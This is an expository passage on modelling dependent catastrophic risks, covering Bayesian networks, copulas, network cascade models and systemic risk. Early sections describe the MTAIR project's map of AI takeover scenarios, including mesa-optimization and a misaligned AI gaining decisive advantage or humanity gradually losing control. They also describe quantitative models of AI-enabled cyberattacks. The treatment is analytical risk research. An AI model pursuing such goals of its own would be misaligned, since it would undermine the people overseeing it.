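The largest attempt to draw such a diagram for an existential risk concerns AI. In 2021 *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, began mapping the disagreements over whether advanced AI will cause a catastrophe. The series started from a diagram that Ben Cottier and Rohin Shah had drawn two years earlier.

The map consists of modules, each with its own nodes and arrows. Some cover inputs, such as progress in hardware, neuroscience and AI research. These feed modules on how people might build high-level machine intelligence, meaning broadly human-level AI, and on whether its abilities would grow gradually or in a sudden jump. Another module covers mesa-optimization, in which training produces a model that pursues goals of its own. Others cover whether safety research could align an AI in advance, or whether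 people could correct its behavior as they went along. The map ends in two kinds of catastrophe, one in which a misaligned AI or a group of them gains a decisive advantage over everyone else, and one in which humanity gradually loses control.

Some hypotheses affect several modules. One module collects analogies, such as one with human evolution, and general beliefs about intelligence. These affect estimates of both when human-level AI will arrive and how fast it will improve afterward, so a person who rejected one of the analogies might have to revise both estimates. Another such hypothesis is that advanced AI will act as an agent with goals. This affects whether an AI would try to modify itself or design a successor, which affects the chance of a very fast takeoff and in turn the chance of catastrophe.

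When a node matters in more than one module, the software can display a copy linked to the original, so a change to the probability in one place applies everywhere. This avoids the mistake of the analyst who entered the director's silence in a fault tree as two events.

An arrow from A to B on the map means that information about A should change someone's estimate of B, even if A does not cause B. The soundness of an analogy with evolution, for example, can bear on other beliefs, but nobody can intervene to change it. The map can therefore help people work out what to believe, but its arrows alone do not show what an action would achieve.

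The project also planned to collect probabilities from experts and run a Monte Carlo simulation, in which a computer draws values at random thousands of times and records the results. Users would then have been able to replace any estimate with their own. In 2021 this part was still mostly a plan. The summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes an initial version of the software that could accept probability estimates.

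A later project tried to automate the mapping. A language model reads a text and extracts its claims and the connections between them, and the software attaches probabilities only after a person has checked the structure. The system's typical errors can hide a shared cause. For example, if a sentence argues that commercial pressure could undo technical progress on alignment, the software might record a claim about alignment and a claim about incentives but miss the link between them. Anyone calculating from the result would then treat the two claims as independent. The project left wider testing of the system for later.

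The same project suggested four ways to handle correlations that a network omits. An analyst can add a hidden common cause, such as a research culture that influences both progress in AI capabilities and spending on safety. The hidden cause works like G in the example above, except that nobody observes it directly and its probabilities come from judgment. An analyst can also build several models with different correlations and combine their results. The other two methods are copulas and sensitivity bounds.

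### Copulas and bounds

A copula is a function that joins separate probability distributions into a dependent whole. Let F₁(x) be the probability that one quantity is at most x, and F₂(y) the probability that another is at most y. The probability that both hold is then

F(x, y) = C(F₁(x), F₂(y))

where C is the copula. The marginal probabilities are all in F₁ and F₂, and C contains only the dependence. An analyst can therefore try different kinds of dependence while keeping each risk's own probability fixed.

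Copulas are useful when an analyst expects two risks to be related but cannot say why. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) recommend them for failures that may occur together across many AI agents, but warn that choosing the right one can be hard.

The choice of copula matters most for rare events. Suppose each of two disasters has a hidden severity score that follows a normal distribution, the scores have a correlation of 0.5, and each disaster happens when its score is in the worst 10%. This model uses a Gaussian copula. The probability of both disasters is 3.2%, compared with 1% if they were independent, so if one happens, the other has a 32% chance of happening too. If each disaster instead happens only when its score is in the worst 0.1%, that chance falls to about 5%. Under another common choice, a Student's t copula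 with the same correlation and four degrees of freedom, the chance levels off near 25% as the disasters become rarer. An analyst with plenty of data on ordinary bad years might struggle to tell the two copulas apart, and would have almost no data on the years in which they differ most.

A copula also has no arrows. It can represent how often two disasters coincide, but an analyst cannot use it to calculate the effect of removing their shared cause.

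If the correlation is unknown, an analyst can use the Fréchet bounds to calculate the result at both extremes. For X and Y above, the chance of at least one catastrophe lies between 4.4% and 7.5%, and the chance of both lies between zero and 3.1%. If the same decision is best throughout the range, the analyst does not need to estimate the correlation.

### AI risk models of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have recently begun building quantitative models of harm from AI, but some related work uses only diagrams. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) maps six kinds of catastrophe, from biological weapons to a gradual loss of control, without assigning probabilities. Each catastrophe has its own flowchart, so a factor that contributes to two catastrophes would have to appear in two flowcharts.

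Touzet and colleagues argue that analysts should derive their estimates from such scenarios and allow for dependence between the steps, which they say published estimates of AI risk tend to neglect. They give the example of a system that detects phishing, or fraudulent messages that trick people into giving up passwords. Attackers learn from their first 100 failures, so the 101st attempt is more dangerous than an analyst would estimate by treating each attempt as an independent draw with the same chance of success. Touzet and colleagues favor Bayesian networks for modeling such dependence, but note that the graph itself is a strong assumption and hard to validate fully. They also point to work by Elija Perrier, one of their coauthors, that combines copulas with Markov chains, in which each stage of a process depends on the stage before it.

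In *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), Murray, Barrett and colleagues developed a method for estimating risks from AI and tried it on cyberattacks. Analysts choose representative scenarios, each with a type of attacker, target and attack, and break them into steps. They estimate the risk without AI and select indicators of AI capability, mainly scores on standard tests. Experts then judge how an AI with a given score would change each estimate, and a simulation combines their answers. The expected damage depends on the number of attackers, the attempts each one makes, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the harm it does. A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method in detail and represents the risk without AI as a Bayesian network.

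The method handles some shared causes well. If several steps depend on the attacker's skill, the analyst can make skill a parent of all of them. If two routes to the target share a step, the analyst calculates that step once instead of treating the routes as independent. Each run of the simulation takes all its values from a single expert, so pessimism about one step carries over to the next. This avoids the mixing of answers that roughly halved the estimate in *Dissolving AI Risk*.

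Murray and colleagues left out other dependencies for simplicity. They considered copulas but did not use them, and they advise analysts to avoid steps whose outcome would send the attack down a different path. They acknowledge that more people would probably attack if attacks were more likely to succeed, but their model does not include this effect. Leaving it out can make the estimate too low. Suppose AI is equally likely to give attackers little help or great help. With little help, 10 people attack and each succeeds with probability 0.1. With great help, 50 people attack and each succeeds with probability 0.5. The expected number of successful attacks is the average of 1 and 25, which is 13. Multiplying the average number of attackers by the average chance of success gives only 30 × 0.3 = 9.

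Experts may need up to a month of part-time work for a single model of this kind, so Murray and colleagues also tried using a language model in their place. They gave it descriptions of five cybersecurity specialists to role-play and averaged the five estimates. The language model probably makes many of the same errors in all five roles, so the average is likely to be less informative than estimates from five separate people.

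AI developers have published thresholds at which a system would be too dangerous to release without further safeguards, but most describe what the system can do, not how likely it is to cause harm. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) proposes a Bayesian network to inform the decisions that companies and regulators face. Its final node would give the probability that a risk has become intolerable. The paper sketches a network for phishing, whose nodes include the AI's command of language and the quality of email filters, and whose outcome is whether an employee opens a malicious message. This network is only an illustration, and Jackson and colleagues found no standard method for turning test results into the probabilities it would need.

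They suggest several uses for a finished network. An analyst could vary each input to see which most affects the result, enter an imagined future and read off the risk, or enter a bad outcome and work backward to its likely causes. Working backward is a form of observing, so it can identify the most likely cause, as observing X pointed to G. Finding the best remedy requires a separate calculation in which the analyst changes each node in turn.

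### How much dependence to include

Most analysts currently assume that the parameters of their AI risk models are independent, according to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which Jackson and colleagues wrote after a workshop with 22 experts. They say the assumption is rarely justified. For example, an AI that is good at writing malicious software is probably also good at helping it escape detection.

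They still see a strong practical case for simple models. Five parameters have ten pairwise correlations, and ten parameters have 45. Each correlation needs an estimate, and the research that Hermann and Lampesberger review suggests that experts find dependence especially hard to judge. The uncertainty in these estimates may outweigh the benefit of including them. Participants at the workshop also worried that a detailed model built on poor data would look more accurate than it was.

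The tables in a Bayesian network grow even faster than the number of correlations. A yes-or-no node with three yes-or-no parents needs eight probabilities, and one with ten parents needs 1,024, which is too many to estimate with care. A common shortcut is the noisy-OR gate, which needs only one number for each parent, the probability pⱼ that it alone would produce the effect. If several parents are present, the probability of the effect is 1 minus the product of their values of (1 − pⱼ). With two parents at 0.1 and 0.2, this gives 1 − 0.9 × 0.8, or 0.28. But the shortcut assumes that each cause acts separately. If a war and a pandemic were each survivable alone but deadly together, a noisy-OR gate would understate the danger.

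Feedback makes a Bayesian network larger, because the network cannot contain a loop. Suppose an analyst thinks that conflict encourages weapons research and that weapons research worsens conflict. The analyst has to draw both variables again for each period, with arrows running from one period to the next. Every extra period needs more nodes, and more probabilities if the relationships change over time.

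These drawbacks are real, but leaving a correlation out amounts to estimating it at zero. If every step of an attack depends on the AI's capability, an analyst who leaves out the correlation between steps will underestimate the chance that they all succeed. The same error arose with the review boards in ASI-PATH.

An analyst can also include dependence without estimating all 45 correlations. If ten yes-or-no steps share one yes-or-no parent, the analyst needs two probabilities for each step and one for the parent, 21 in all. Treating the steps as independent takes ten. The eleven extra numbers produce a correlation between every pair of steps. Experts may also find these probabilities easier to estimate than correlations, because "how likely is this step if the AI is highly capable?" is a more natural question than "how correlated are these two steps?" A network with a few such parents would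 miss some correlations, but it could include the shared causes most likely to change the result.

The right amount of detail also depends on the purpose. According to the workshop paper, a rough model may be good enough for ranking safeguards, even if its estimate of the total risk is too low. Someone using a model to declare a system safe needs an upper limit on the risk, but assuming that the steps of an attack are independent tends to make the estimate too low.

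### Models without outcomes to check them against

Engineers can check a flood model against records of past floods, but no such records exist for existential catastrophes. Dependence between these catastrophes would be even harder to measure than their individual probabilities. In the example with G, the chance of both catastrophes in a century is 0.25% with the shared cause and 0.14% without it. It would take thousands of centuries of observation to tell those figures apart.

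The workshop paper points out that nobody can show that a model is valid without comparing it with the outcomes it is meant to help people avoid. Modelers therefore must settle for partial checks. Jackson and colleagues' phishing study proposes asking whether a network matches established accounts of how attacks unfold, whether it leaves out important variables, and whether it would have predicted recent incidents. Murray and colleagues secretly altered three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a cybersecurity expert for review, and the expert objected to all three. This suggests that experts can catch planted errors, at least in a field they know well, but not that the other nine estimates were right.

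Experiments can test single arrows. In an uplift study, some participants attempt a task with an AI's help and others without it, so the researchers are intervening, not just observing. If novices with AI access do better at two steps of an attack, access is a shared cause of success at both. Researchers can then compare the size of the effect with the number in the model's table. They cannot test the arrows from a breakdown in great-power relations this way.

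The workshop paper also recommends building several models with different structures. It argues that people can have more confidence in the estimates if they agree, and can see which assumptions matter most if they don't. But models can share errors just as safeguards can. Analysts may draw on the same experts and test scores, and two models that both treat the steps of an attack as independent could produce similar estimates that are far too low.

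## Failures that spread from one system to another

A power grid needs communication lines to control it, and the communication lines need power. To represent this loop in a Bayesian network, an analyst would have to draw both systems again for every period. A cascade model instead gives each node a rule for failing that depends on which of its neighbors have failed. The analyst makes one or more nodes fail, then reapplies the rules until nothing changes. Unlike a fault tree, which works backward from one top event, a cascade model works forward from a shock, and the analyst can try many shocks on the same network.

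Failure that spreads between systems changes the total risk differently from a shared cause. Suppose two systems each have an independent 10% chance of failing on their own, and that when only one does, it brings down the other half the time. The chance that at least one fails is 19%, the same as without the link, because failure can spread only after one system has failed. The link raises the chance that both fail from 1% to 10%, and each system's overall chance of failing from 10% to 14.5%. In this example, the link adds to the risk of catastrophe only if humanity could survive the loss of at least one of the systems alone.

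### A rule for when neighbors fail

The sociologist Duncan Watts wanted to explain why a system that has withstood many small shocks sometimes collapses after another just like them. In the model he proposed in *A simple model of global cascades on random networks* (2002), each node switches from "off" to "on" once at least a fraction φ of its neighbors are on, and it never switches back. He had in mind people who copy each other's decisions, but "on" can also mean "failed".

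For example, suppose six countries trade grain along these routes:

A–B, A–C, B–D, C–D, D–E, E–F

Suppose each country bans grain exports once at least 40% of its trading partners have done so. Country A has a bad harvest and imposes a ban.

| Step | New bans | Partners that already have bans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | B and C | 1 of 2 each |
| 2 | D | 2 of 3 |
| 3 | E | 1 of 2 |
| 4 | F | 1 of 1 |

The result depends on where the shock starts. If F had imposed the first ban, E would have followed, but only one of D's three partners would have had a ban, so the cascade would have stopped.

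Either removing or adding a route can stop the cascade that starts at A. Without the route from A to C, B would still follow A, but D would again have only one partner in three with a ban. With an extra route between B and C, each would have three partners instead of two, so A's ban alone would not lead either to impose its own. An added link gives failure another way to spread, but it also makes the nodes it connects less dependent on any one neighbor.

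Watts calls a node vulnerable if one failed neighbor is enough to make it fail, which means that it has at most 1/φ neighbors. In a large network, a small shock can spread widely only if the vulnerable nodes form a large connected group. Let pₖ be the share of nodes with k neighbors, ρₖ the probability that such a node is vulnerable, and z the average number of neighbors. The condition for a widespread cascade is

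Σ k(k − 1) ρₖ pₖ > z

Dividing both sides by z turns the left side into the average number of further links through which a node reached by following a random link could pass on the failure. Nodes that are not vulnerable count as zero. When this average is above one, the failure can keep growing.

In a random network, every pair of nodes is equally likely to be linked. If a node fails once 18% of its neighbors have failed (a threshold of 0.18), one failed neighbor is enough to bring down any node with up to five neighbors. When nodes have four neighbors on average, each early failure causes about 1.7 more, and a small shock can spread through the network. When they have eight, each causes only about 0.3 more, and a small shock dies out. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review, approximates the range in which widespread cascades are possible as an average of between 1 and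 1/φ neighbors, where φ is the threshold. Below 1, the network consists of small, disconnected groups. The standard disease models that the review compares with Watts's model have no upper limit, because extra contacts only help an infection spread.

Networks just inside the upper limit are the easiest to mistake for safe ones. Most of their nodes have so many neighbors that one neighbor's failure does not affect them, and nearly every shock dies out at once. But if a shock reaches the connected group of vulnerable nodes, their failure leaves other nodes with several failed neighbors, and almost the whole network fails. In one set of 1,000 simulated shocks near this limit, Watts found one cascade, which spread through the entire system. Nothing about the shock itself distinguished it from the other 999. A long record of minor failures would therefore be poor evidence that such a network is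 safe.

Watts's condition applies only to small shocks. In the trade example with the extra route between B and C, a ban by A alone does not spread. If one drought leads both A and D to ban exports, two of the three trading partners of B and of C have bans, and all six countries end up banning exports. A shared cause can therefore start a cascade that neither of its direct effects would have started alone.

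Watts acknowledged that too little data existed on the sizes of real cascades to tell which systems behave like his model.

### Two networks that need each other

*Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) models systems such as a power grid and the computers that control it. Each power station is paired with one computer. A station or computer works only if its partner works and it still belongs to the largest connected group in its own network.

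Suppose some power stations fail at random. The computers that depend on them lose power, which cuts other computers off from the main communication network. Those computers and the stations they control also stop working. This breaks up the power grid further, and the process repeats until no more failures follow or both networks are destroyed.

The mathematics is simplest for large random networks. Let k be the average number of links per node within each network, p the fraction of nodes left after the initial failures, and P the fraction that still works at the end. In a single network,

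P = p(1 − e^(−kP))

The term e^(−kP) is the probability that a node has no link to the working group. In the coupled system, a node needs a link to the working group in its own network, and its partner needs one in the other, so the equations of Buldyrev and colleagues reduce to

P = p(1 − e^(−kP))²

With an average of four links per node, the two formulas give these results:

| Nodes left after the initial failures | Still working, single network | Still working, coupled networks |
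|---|---|---|
| 70% | 65% | 56% |
| 65% | 59% | 46% |
| 62% | 55% | 37% |
| 61% | 54% | 0% |
| 30% | 9% | 0% |
| 25% | 0% | 0% |

The single network shrinks gradually and disappears when the initial failures leave only 1/k of the nodes, or 25%. The coupled networks collapse sooner, when the initial failures leave less than about 2.46/k, or 61%. Just before this point 31% of the nodes still work, and just after it almost none do.

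*Catastrophic Cascade of Failures in Interdependent Networks* (Havlin, Araújo and colleagues, 2010), a review by several of the same researchers, describes how such a collapse unfolds in simulations of networks with 128,000 nodes. Just past the critical point, the cascade goes through many stages in which few more nodes fail, so an observer might think the worst was over before the rest of the system suddenly fails.

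Whether the collapse is abrupt depends on how many nodes in each network need a node in the other to function. Computers with emergency generators, for example, can keep working when their power station fails. In the simulations Havlin and colleagues review, the collapse was abrupt when 80% of the nodes in each network depended on the other, but gradual when only 10% did.

They also give a real example, the blackout that affected all of Italy on September 28, 2003, which they attribute to the coupling between the country's power and communication networks. A map shows one failed power station shutting down four servers, whose loss disconnects three more, until a blackout covers more than half of the system. The caption calls this a "cartoon" of a typical cascade in the model, not a reconstruction of what happened that night. The stations and servers are in their real locations, but the links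 between the two networks are based on the assumption that each server depends on the nearest station. To show that failures passed back and forth between the networks in 2003, investigators would need records of which servers and stations failed, and in what order. Power grids can also fail in a way the model leaves out, when current shifts from a failed line to others and overloads them. The map therefore gives little evidence that the model's prediction for a network like Italy's is right.

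### Nodes with many links

Many real networks have hubs, which are nodes with far more links than average. In a single network, hubs protect against random failures, because most failures hit the far more numerous ordinary nodes and the hubs hold the rest together. But an attacker who targets the hubs can break up the network very quickly, as Artime, Grassia and colleagues (2025) note in their review of this research, *Robustness and resilience of complex networks*. Hubs can also start cascades. In Watts's model, when the group of vulnerable nodes is small, a node with ten times the average number of links is about ten times as likely to trigger a widespread cascade.

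Buldyrev and colleagues found that coupling networks can reverse the protection that hubs give a single network against random failures. Among coupled networks with the same average number of links per node, those with more hubs collapsed after fewer random failures. One reason is that a hub may depend on a poorly connected node in the other network. If each link fails independently with probability 0.3, a hub with ten links loses all of them about six times in a million. If the node it depends on has only one link, that node is cut off 30% of the time, and the hub then fails too.

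The other reason is that, if the average number of links is fixed, more hubs mean more nodes with only one or two links, and these are the easiest to cut off. Losing such nodes does little harm to the rest of a single network, but in coupled networks each one takes down its partner, which may be a hub.

This result assumes that the two networks pair their nodes at random. If hubs depended mostly on other hubs, fewer of them would have weak partners. In *Multilayer network science*, a review of research on connected networks, Aleta, Teixeira and colleagues (2025) report that coupling can help or hinder the spread of a disturbance, depending on correlations such as hubs pairing with hubs. Adding links therefore does not reliably make a system safer or more fragile.

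### A model of global risks

The networks above are abstract, but *Failure dynamics of the global risk network* (Szymanski, Lin and colleagues, 2013) tried to fit a cascade model to real global risks. The model's nodes are 50 risks from the World Economic Forum's 2013 report on global risks, including financial crises, food shortages, pandemics and the spread of weapons of mass destruction. For that report, more than 1,000 experts scored how likely each risk was to occur within ten years, on a scale from 1 to 5, and each expert could name up to ten pairs of risks that influenced each other.

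Szymanski and colleagues then used news reports, academic articles and Wikipedia to judge whether each risk was active in each month from 2000 to 2012. In their model, an inactive risk can start spontaneously or be triggered by an active risk linked to it. They compare this to a city where some houses catch fire by themselves and others catch fire from burning neighbors. An active risk ends at a rate that does not depend on the risks linked to it.

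Nobody can observe directly whether a risk started spontaneously or because of another one. To separate the two, the researchers converted each expert score into a number p between 0 and 1, so that a score of 3 becomes 0.5. If n linked risks stay active for a whole decade, the probability that the risk starts during that decade is

1 − (1 − p)^(α + βn)

The parameter α sets the rate at which risks start spontaneously, β the rate at which linked risks trigger them, and γ how long they last. Szymanski and colleagues chose the three values that made the historical record most probable, with α at 0.365 and β at 0.14. With these values, a risk with a score of 3 has a 22% chance of starting in a decade if no linked risk is active, and a 52% chance if five are. Three active linked risks add slightly more to the rate than spontaneous starts do.

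In simulations, an average of 13.8 of the 50 risks were active at any time, compared with 10.75 in a version without triggering that was fitted separately to the same record. The risks that triggered the most others were severe income inequality, chronic government deficits, rising greenhouse gas emissions, water shortages and failure to adapt to climate change.

This ranking adds little to the likelihood scores the experts had already given. Ranking the risks by those scores alone produces the same top four and changes only the fifth. This is partly because the model uses the same score to set both how often a risk starts and how long it lasts. With the fitted values, a risk with a score of 3 lasts about a year, while one with a score of 4 lasts more than 11 years and so has far longer to trigger others. The number of links also matters. Cyberattacks, for example, start often in the model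 but trigger few other risks.

Szymanski and colleagues tested whether the links mattered by comparing the models with and without triggering. The record was about 90 times as probable under the model with triggering, a statistically significant difference at the 1% level. A model that ignored the expert data and treated all risks alike did much worse than either. In a later study from the same group, *Evolution of threats in the global risk network*, Niu, Moussawi and colleagues (2018) report that the original model also outperformed 60 alternatives.

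These comparisons measure how well each model fits 13 years of events, not how well it predicts new ones. The experts also answered after most of those events had happened. If the financial crisis of 2008 led them to link bank failures to government deficits, the links would fit the record of that crisis, but that fit would not show that they could predict the next one.

### What the experts' links mean

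Szymanski and colleagues let every link in this network carry failure in both directions, so if rising emissions can trigger water shortages in the model, water shortages can also trigger rising emissions. A single expert was enough to create a link, which resulted in 515 links, or 42% of all possible pairs.

Ellinas, Allan and Coombe, in *Evaluating the role of risk networks in risk identification, classification and emergence*, raise a more basic problem with work such as that of Szymanski and colleagues. The Forum's survey for its 2017 report asked for the "most strongly connected" risks, and an expert might link two risks because one causes the other or because they are similar. The risk with the most links could start large cascades if the links are causal, but if they reflect similarity, it only resembles many other risks. The survey also limited how many pairs each expert could name,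 which distorts the total number of links.

Ellinas and colleagues instead link 143 risks reported by insurers according to how many characteristics they share. This makes the meaning of a link clear, but they then simulate cascades in which a risk triggers others that resemble it. In one result, European data protection rules trigger an average of 33 other risks. Similarity alone does not justify assuming that one risk triggers another, because the same conditions may produce both.

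A shared cause could also explain why the model with triggering fits the historical record better. For example, a recession might cause a debt crisis and, a few months later, unrest. If experts had linked the debt crisis and the unrest, the model would count the unrest as triggered by the debt crisis.

More data of the same kind would help with only part of this problem. In *Limits of Risk Predictability in a Cascading Alternating Renewal Process Model*, Lin, Moussawi and colleagues (2017) simulated fires in artificial cities with known rates, then tried to recover those rates from the record of fires. The rates of spontaneous and spreading fires were the hardest to estimate, because an error in one can offset an error in the other. The typical error was inversely proportional to the square root of the record's length, so halving the error took a record four times as long. Even a perfect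 estimate would assume that the links were right. When Szymanski and colleagues tested how sensitive their results were to errors by the experts, they varied the likelihood scores but not the links.

### When two firms fail together

Tax records provide much better evidence of which firms depend on which. Fialkowski, Havlin and Thurner (2026), in *Catastrophic disruption cascades driven by the nonlinearity of systemic risk*, used Ecuador's 2015 sales tax data to map 3.4 million links between 86,385 firms and their suppliers. They then simulated the effects of firms failing, alone or together.

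In one supply-chain model, a firm that loses an essential input has to cut production, which affects its customers and reduces its other suppliers' sales. Customers can replace a failed supplier if enough of its industry is still operating. The model divides the failed firm's sales by the remaining output of its industry, up to a maximum of 1. The smaller this ratio, the smaller the effect on customers.

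Suppose a customer relies on a small supplier for an essential input. The supplier accounts for 5% of its industry, a giant for 90% and all other firms for the remaining 5%. The customer's loss depends on the supplier's share divided by the combined share of the firms still operating. If the small supplier fails alone, this ratio is 5/95, and the customer loses only about 5% of its production. If the giant fails too, the ratio is 5/5, and the customer has to stop production completely, even though it never bought anything from the giant. If the customer is itself important, its failure can start a much larger cascade.

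Fialkowski and colleagues compare the damage from a joint failure with the sum of the damage from each failure alone. In the most extreme case, two firms failing separately would reduce national output by a total of 0.36%, but failing together they would reduce it by 94%, 257 times as much. In a smaller network around the seafood industry, the largest cargo handler failing alone would reduce output by 6.5% and a smaller competitor by 0.2%, but together they would reduce it by 35%. Size alone does not predict which pairs are dangerous, since the two largest cargo handlers failing together would do slightly less damage than the sum of their separate effects.

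In a random sample of two million pairs of firms, only 0.14% did more than four times the expected damage when both firms failed, and most of those pairs affected only a small part of the economy. On average, interactions between the two failures raised the damage by just 0.71%. To find the worst combinations, the researchers made groups of 100 or 500 firms fail at once, picked out the groups that did unexpectedly large damage, and identified the firms responsible by removing them one at a time. They found 28 pairs that could eliminate more than 90% of output, although no single firm in these pairs could eliminate more than 10%.

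The small average applies to pairs of firms chosen at random, but a flood, a war or a trade embargo may disable most of one industry in one region, which makes suppliers hard to replace. An analyst who has only measured each firm's importance separately could badly underestimate the damage. Firms in different industries can also form destructive pairs. This was true of 17 of the 32 most destructive pairs, in which the two firms' cascades met in a third industry. Models of losses spreading between banks can lack this effect, because they have no equivalent of replacing a supplier.

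These figures are probably too high, because the model leaves out inventories, price changes and the search for new suppliers, and the tax data do not cover imports. Fialkowski and colleagues note that a large cascade might take months, which would give firms time to adapt, and they describe the results as an upper bound. They still expect joint failures to be disproportionately harmful in a more realistic model, if a severe enough shock can overwhelm firms' ability to adapt.

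### From a cascade to an existential catastrophe

A cascade that disables every node is not necessarily an existential catastrophe. Artime and colleagues explain that much of this research treats a network as working if it is connected, and that researchers have not agreed on how to measure a system's health. Different studies count a network as destroyed when its largest connected group shrinks to 1%, 10%, 18% or 80% of the original size. None of these thresholds measures how many people would die. A national power grid might split in two and still supply both halves, or stay connected but be unable to supply its hospitals.

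Economic measures have a similar weakness. Fialkowski and colleagues add up lost production by value, so a million dollars of soft drinks counts the same as a million dollars of medicine. *Quantitative, Data-driven Network Model for Global Cascading Financial Failure* (Gajewski, Hinge and Denkenberger, 2025) applies a cascade model of world trade to global catastrophes such as nuclear war, but measures the results in financial losses. To get from financial losses to extinction, an analyst would also have to show how lost income leads to lost food, how lost food leads to deaths, and how those deaths leave a population that could not recover.

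The speed of repair also affects whether a cascade spreads at all. Suppose each failed system brings down others at an average rate of 0.2 per month until someone repairs it. If repairs take ten months, each failure leads to two more on average, and the cascade grows. If they take four months, each failure leads to only 0.8 more, and the cascade dies out. In the models of Watts and of Buldyrev and colleagues, failed nodes never recover, so these models may exaggerate the danger when people can make repairs quickly. But repair crews need fuel, spare parts and telephones, which the cascade may have cut off, so a model with a fixed repair time can understate the danger.

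The global risk model includes recovery, but at fixed rates. In one simulation, Szymanski and colleagues started with a single active risk and allowed no risk to start spontaneously. Even when the initial risk was a water shortage, the resulting cascade had a more than 1% chance of lasting over 10,000 months, or more than eight centuries. This assumes that the links and rates of 2013 stay the same throughout. Niu and colleagues note that the Forum revises its list of risks every year, partly because governments and companies respond to threats and some threats decline.

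In the three-layer model of defense in depth against extinction, cascade studies mostly describe how a disaster gets past the response layer and becomes global. They give little evidence about resilience, the layer that determines whether anyone survives. Szymanski and colleagues mention a small historical case in which resilience also failed. The people of Pitcairn and Henderson, two remote Pacific islands, depended on trade with the island of Mangareva. After an environmental disaster on Mangareva, both populations lost this trade, had no replacement for it, and died out. To cause extinction, a worldwide cascade would have to leave every surviving region in that position, including those that grow their own food and depend little on trade.

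## Systemic risk in the study of global catastrophe

The people of Pitcairn and Henderson died out because both islands relied on the same trading partner. Banks can become similarly vulnerable by trying to make themselves safer. Economists call this systemic risk, meaning risk that arises from how the parts of a system are connected, beyond the risk of each part alone. Researchers who study global catastrophe have borrowed the idea.

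*A Review of Micro-Based Systemic Risk Research from Multiple Perspectives* traces the term "systemic risk" to a 1988 speech by Andrew Brimmer, an economist who had served at the US Federal Reserve. It is easily confused with systematic risk, which comes from conditions that affect the whole economy and which no investor can avoid by diversifying. The Bank for International Settlements, which serves the world's central banks, describes systemic risk as a chain reaction in which one party breaks a contract and causes others to default. But banks that owe each other nothing can fail together without this kind of cascade if they own the same assets.

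### Two banks and two assets

Suppose two banks can each invest in two assets, A and B. In any year, each asset has an 8% chance of losing 40% of its value and a 2% chance of losing 80%, and the two assets' losses are independent. A bank fails if it loses more than 25% of its money.

If one bank buys only A and the other buys only B, any loss on an asset ruins the bank that holds it. If both banks split their money evenly, each can survive a 40% loss on one asset, because it loses only 20% of its money. Each bank then fails only if at least one asset loses 80% or both lose 40%, which has a probability of (1 − 0.98²) + 0.08², or 4.6%. But the banks now hold the same assets, so they always fail together.

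| | Each bank fails | At least one fails | Both fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| One asset each | 10% | 19% | 1% |
| Both split evenly | 4.6% | 4.6% | 4.6% |

No other split would make either bank safer, so a bank that considers only its own survival has no reason to choose differently. A regulator might prefer separate portfolios, because if one bank fails, the other can keep lending and take over its customers, but if both fail, lending may stop. In this example, society is better off with separate portfolios if a joint failure does more than five times as much harm as a single one. Nicholas Beale, Robert May and colleagues analyzed this conflict between individual and systemic safety in 2011.

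Real banks also lend to each other, so losses can cascade from one to the next in addition to the exposure they share. Lawrence, Shipman and Collins (2025), in the Cascade Institute report *Global Systemic Stresses*, blame both for the financial crisis of 2007–2009, when trouble in one part of the US mortgage market nearly brought down the global banking system. They regard sameness as a weakness of complex systems in general. For example, a region that plants a single crop may be immune to some pests but lose every field to another. Each farmer who chose the best available variety made a sensible decision, as each bank did.

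### What catastrophe researchers count as shared

Researchers usually study AI, biotechnology, climate change and nuclear war separately, according to the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at the University of Cambridge. Researchers have proposed several frameworks to connect these risks, but they disagree about what the risks have in common.

*Classifying global catastrophic risks* (Avin, Wintle and colleagues, 2018) breaks each scenario into a critical system that fails, a mechanism that spreads the failure around the world, and a failure to prevent or limit the damage. An asteroid impact, for example, becomes a global catastrophe if nobody can deflect the asteroid, dust spreads through the atmosphere, and the loss of sunlight ruins the food supply. Critical systems include the physical conditions for life, the human body, food, health care and utilities. A failure can spread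 through air, water, airports, computer networks and ideas, such as published instructions for making a pathogen.

Avin and colleagues apply the first two parts to eight scenarios and find that asteroid impacts, volcanic super-eruptions and nuclear wars could all cause mass starvation by blocking sunlight. These disasters have different causes and are uncorrelated, but because they share this later step, a method of producing food without much sunlight would help in all three cases.

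The third part covers human failings, from poor judgment of risk to conflicts between states. Before the Fukushima accident, for example, the same Japanese authorities promoted and supervised nuclear power. Avin and colleagues did not extend their table to such failings, because doing so would split each scenario into many. A pandemic that starts because a country neglected to monitor animal diseases, for instance, calls for different reforms from one that starts in a laboratory.

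Liu and colleagues, whose formula combines hazard, vulnerability and exposure, look for shared weaknesses instead. They sort these by how people came to have them:

- Ontological vulnerabilities come with being human, such as the need for regular food.
- Passive ones come from omission, such as having no defense against asteroids.
- Active ones come from negligence, such as security flaws in computer chips that almost everyone uses.
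- Intentional ones exist because someone wants them.

Nuclear deterrence is an example of the last kind. A state that is ready to launch its missiles on warning of an attack accepts some risk of launching them on a false alarm. The economist Kenneth Boulding observed that if nuclear weapons had no chance of going off, they would not deter anyone. Removing an intentional weakness like this is politically harder than building a missing defense, because a government has to persuade the people who rely on the weakness.

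Other work adds amplification and latent risk, two ideas that lists of hazards tend to leave out. Amplification occurs when a system makes a hazard's effects much larger than the direct damage. In March 2021, for example, a single container ship blocked the Suez Canal and cost world trade billions of dollars. Latent risk stays dormant until conditions change. One example is the rapid warming that would follow an interruption of solar geoengineering. Another is the depletion of easily accessible fossil fuels, which does little harm to survival now but might keep survivors of a collapse from industrializing again.

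### Fragility from complexity

Some researchers think technological progress itself makes civilization fragile. In *The Fragile World Hypothesis* (2020), Manheim proposes that if technology keeps developing indefinitely, a shock large enough to cause complete collapse will eventually become almost certain. The danger would come from accumulating useful inventions that depend on each other, even if none of them is dangerous by itself.

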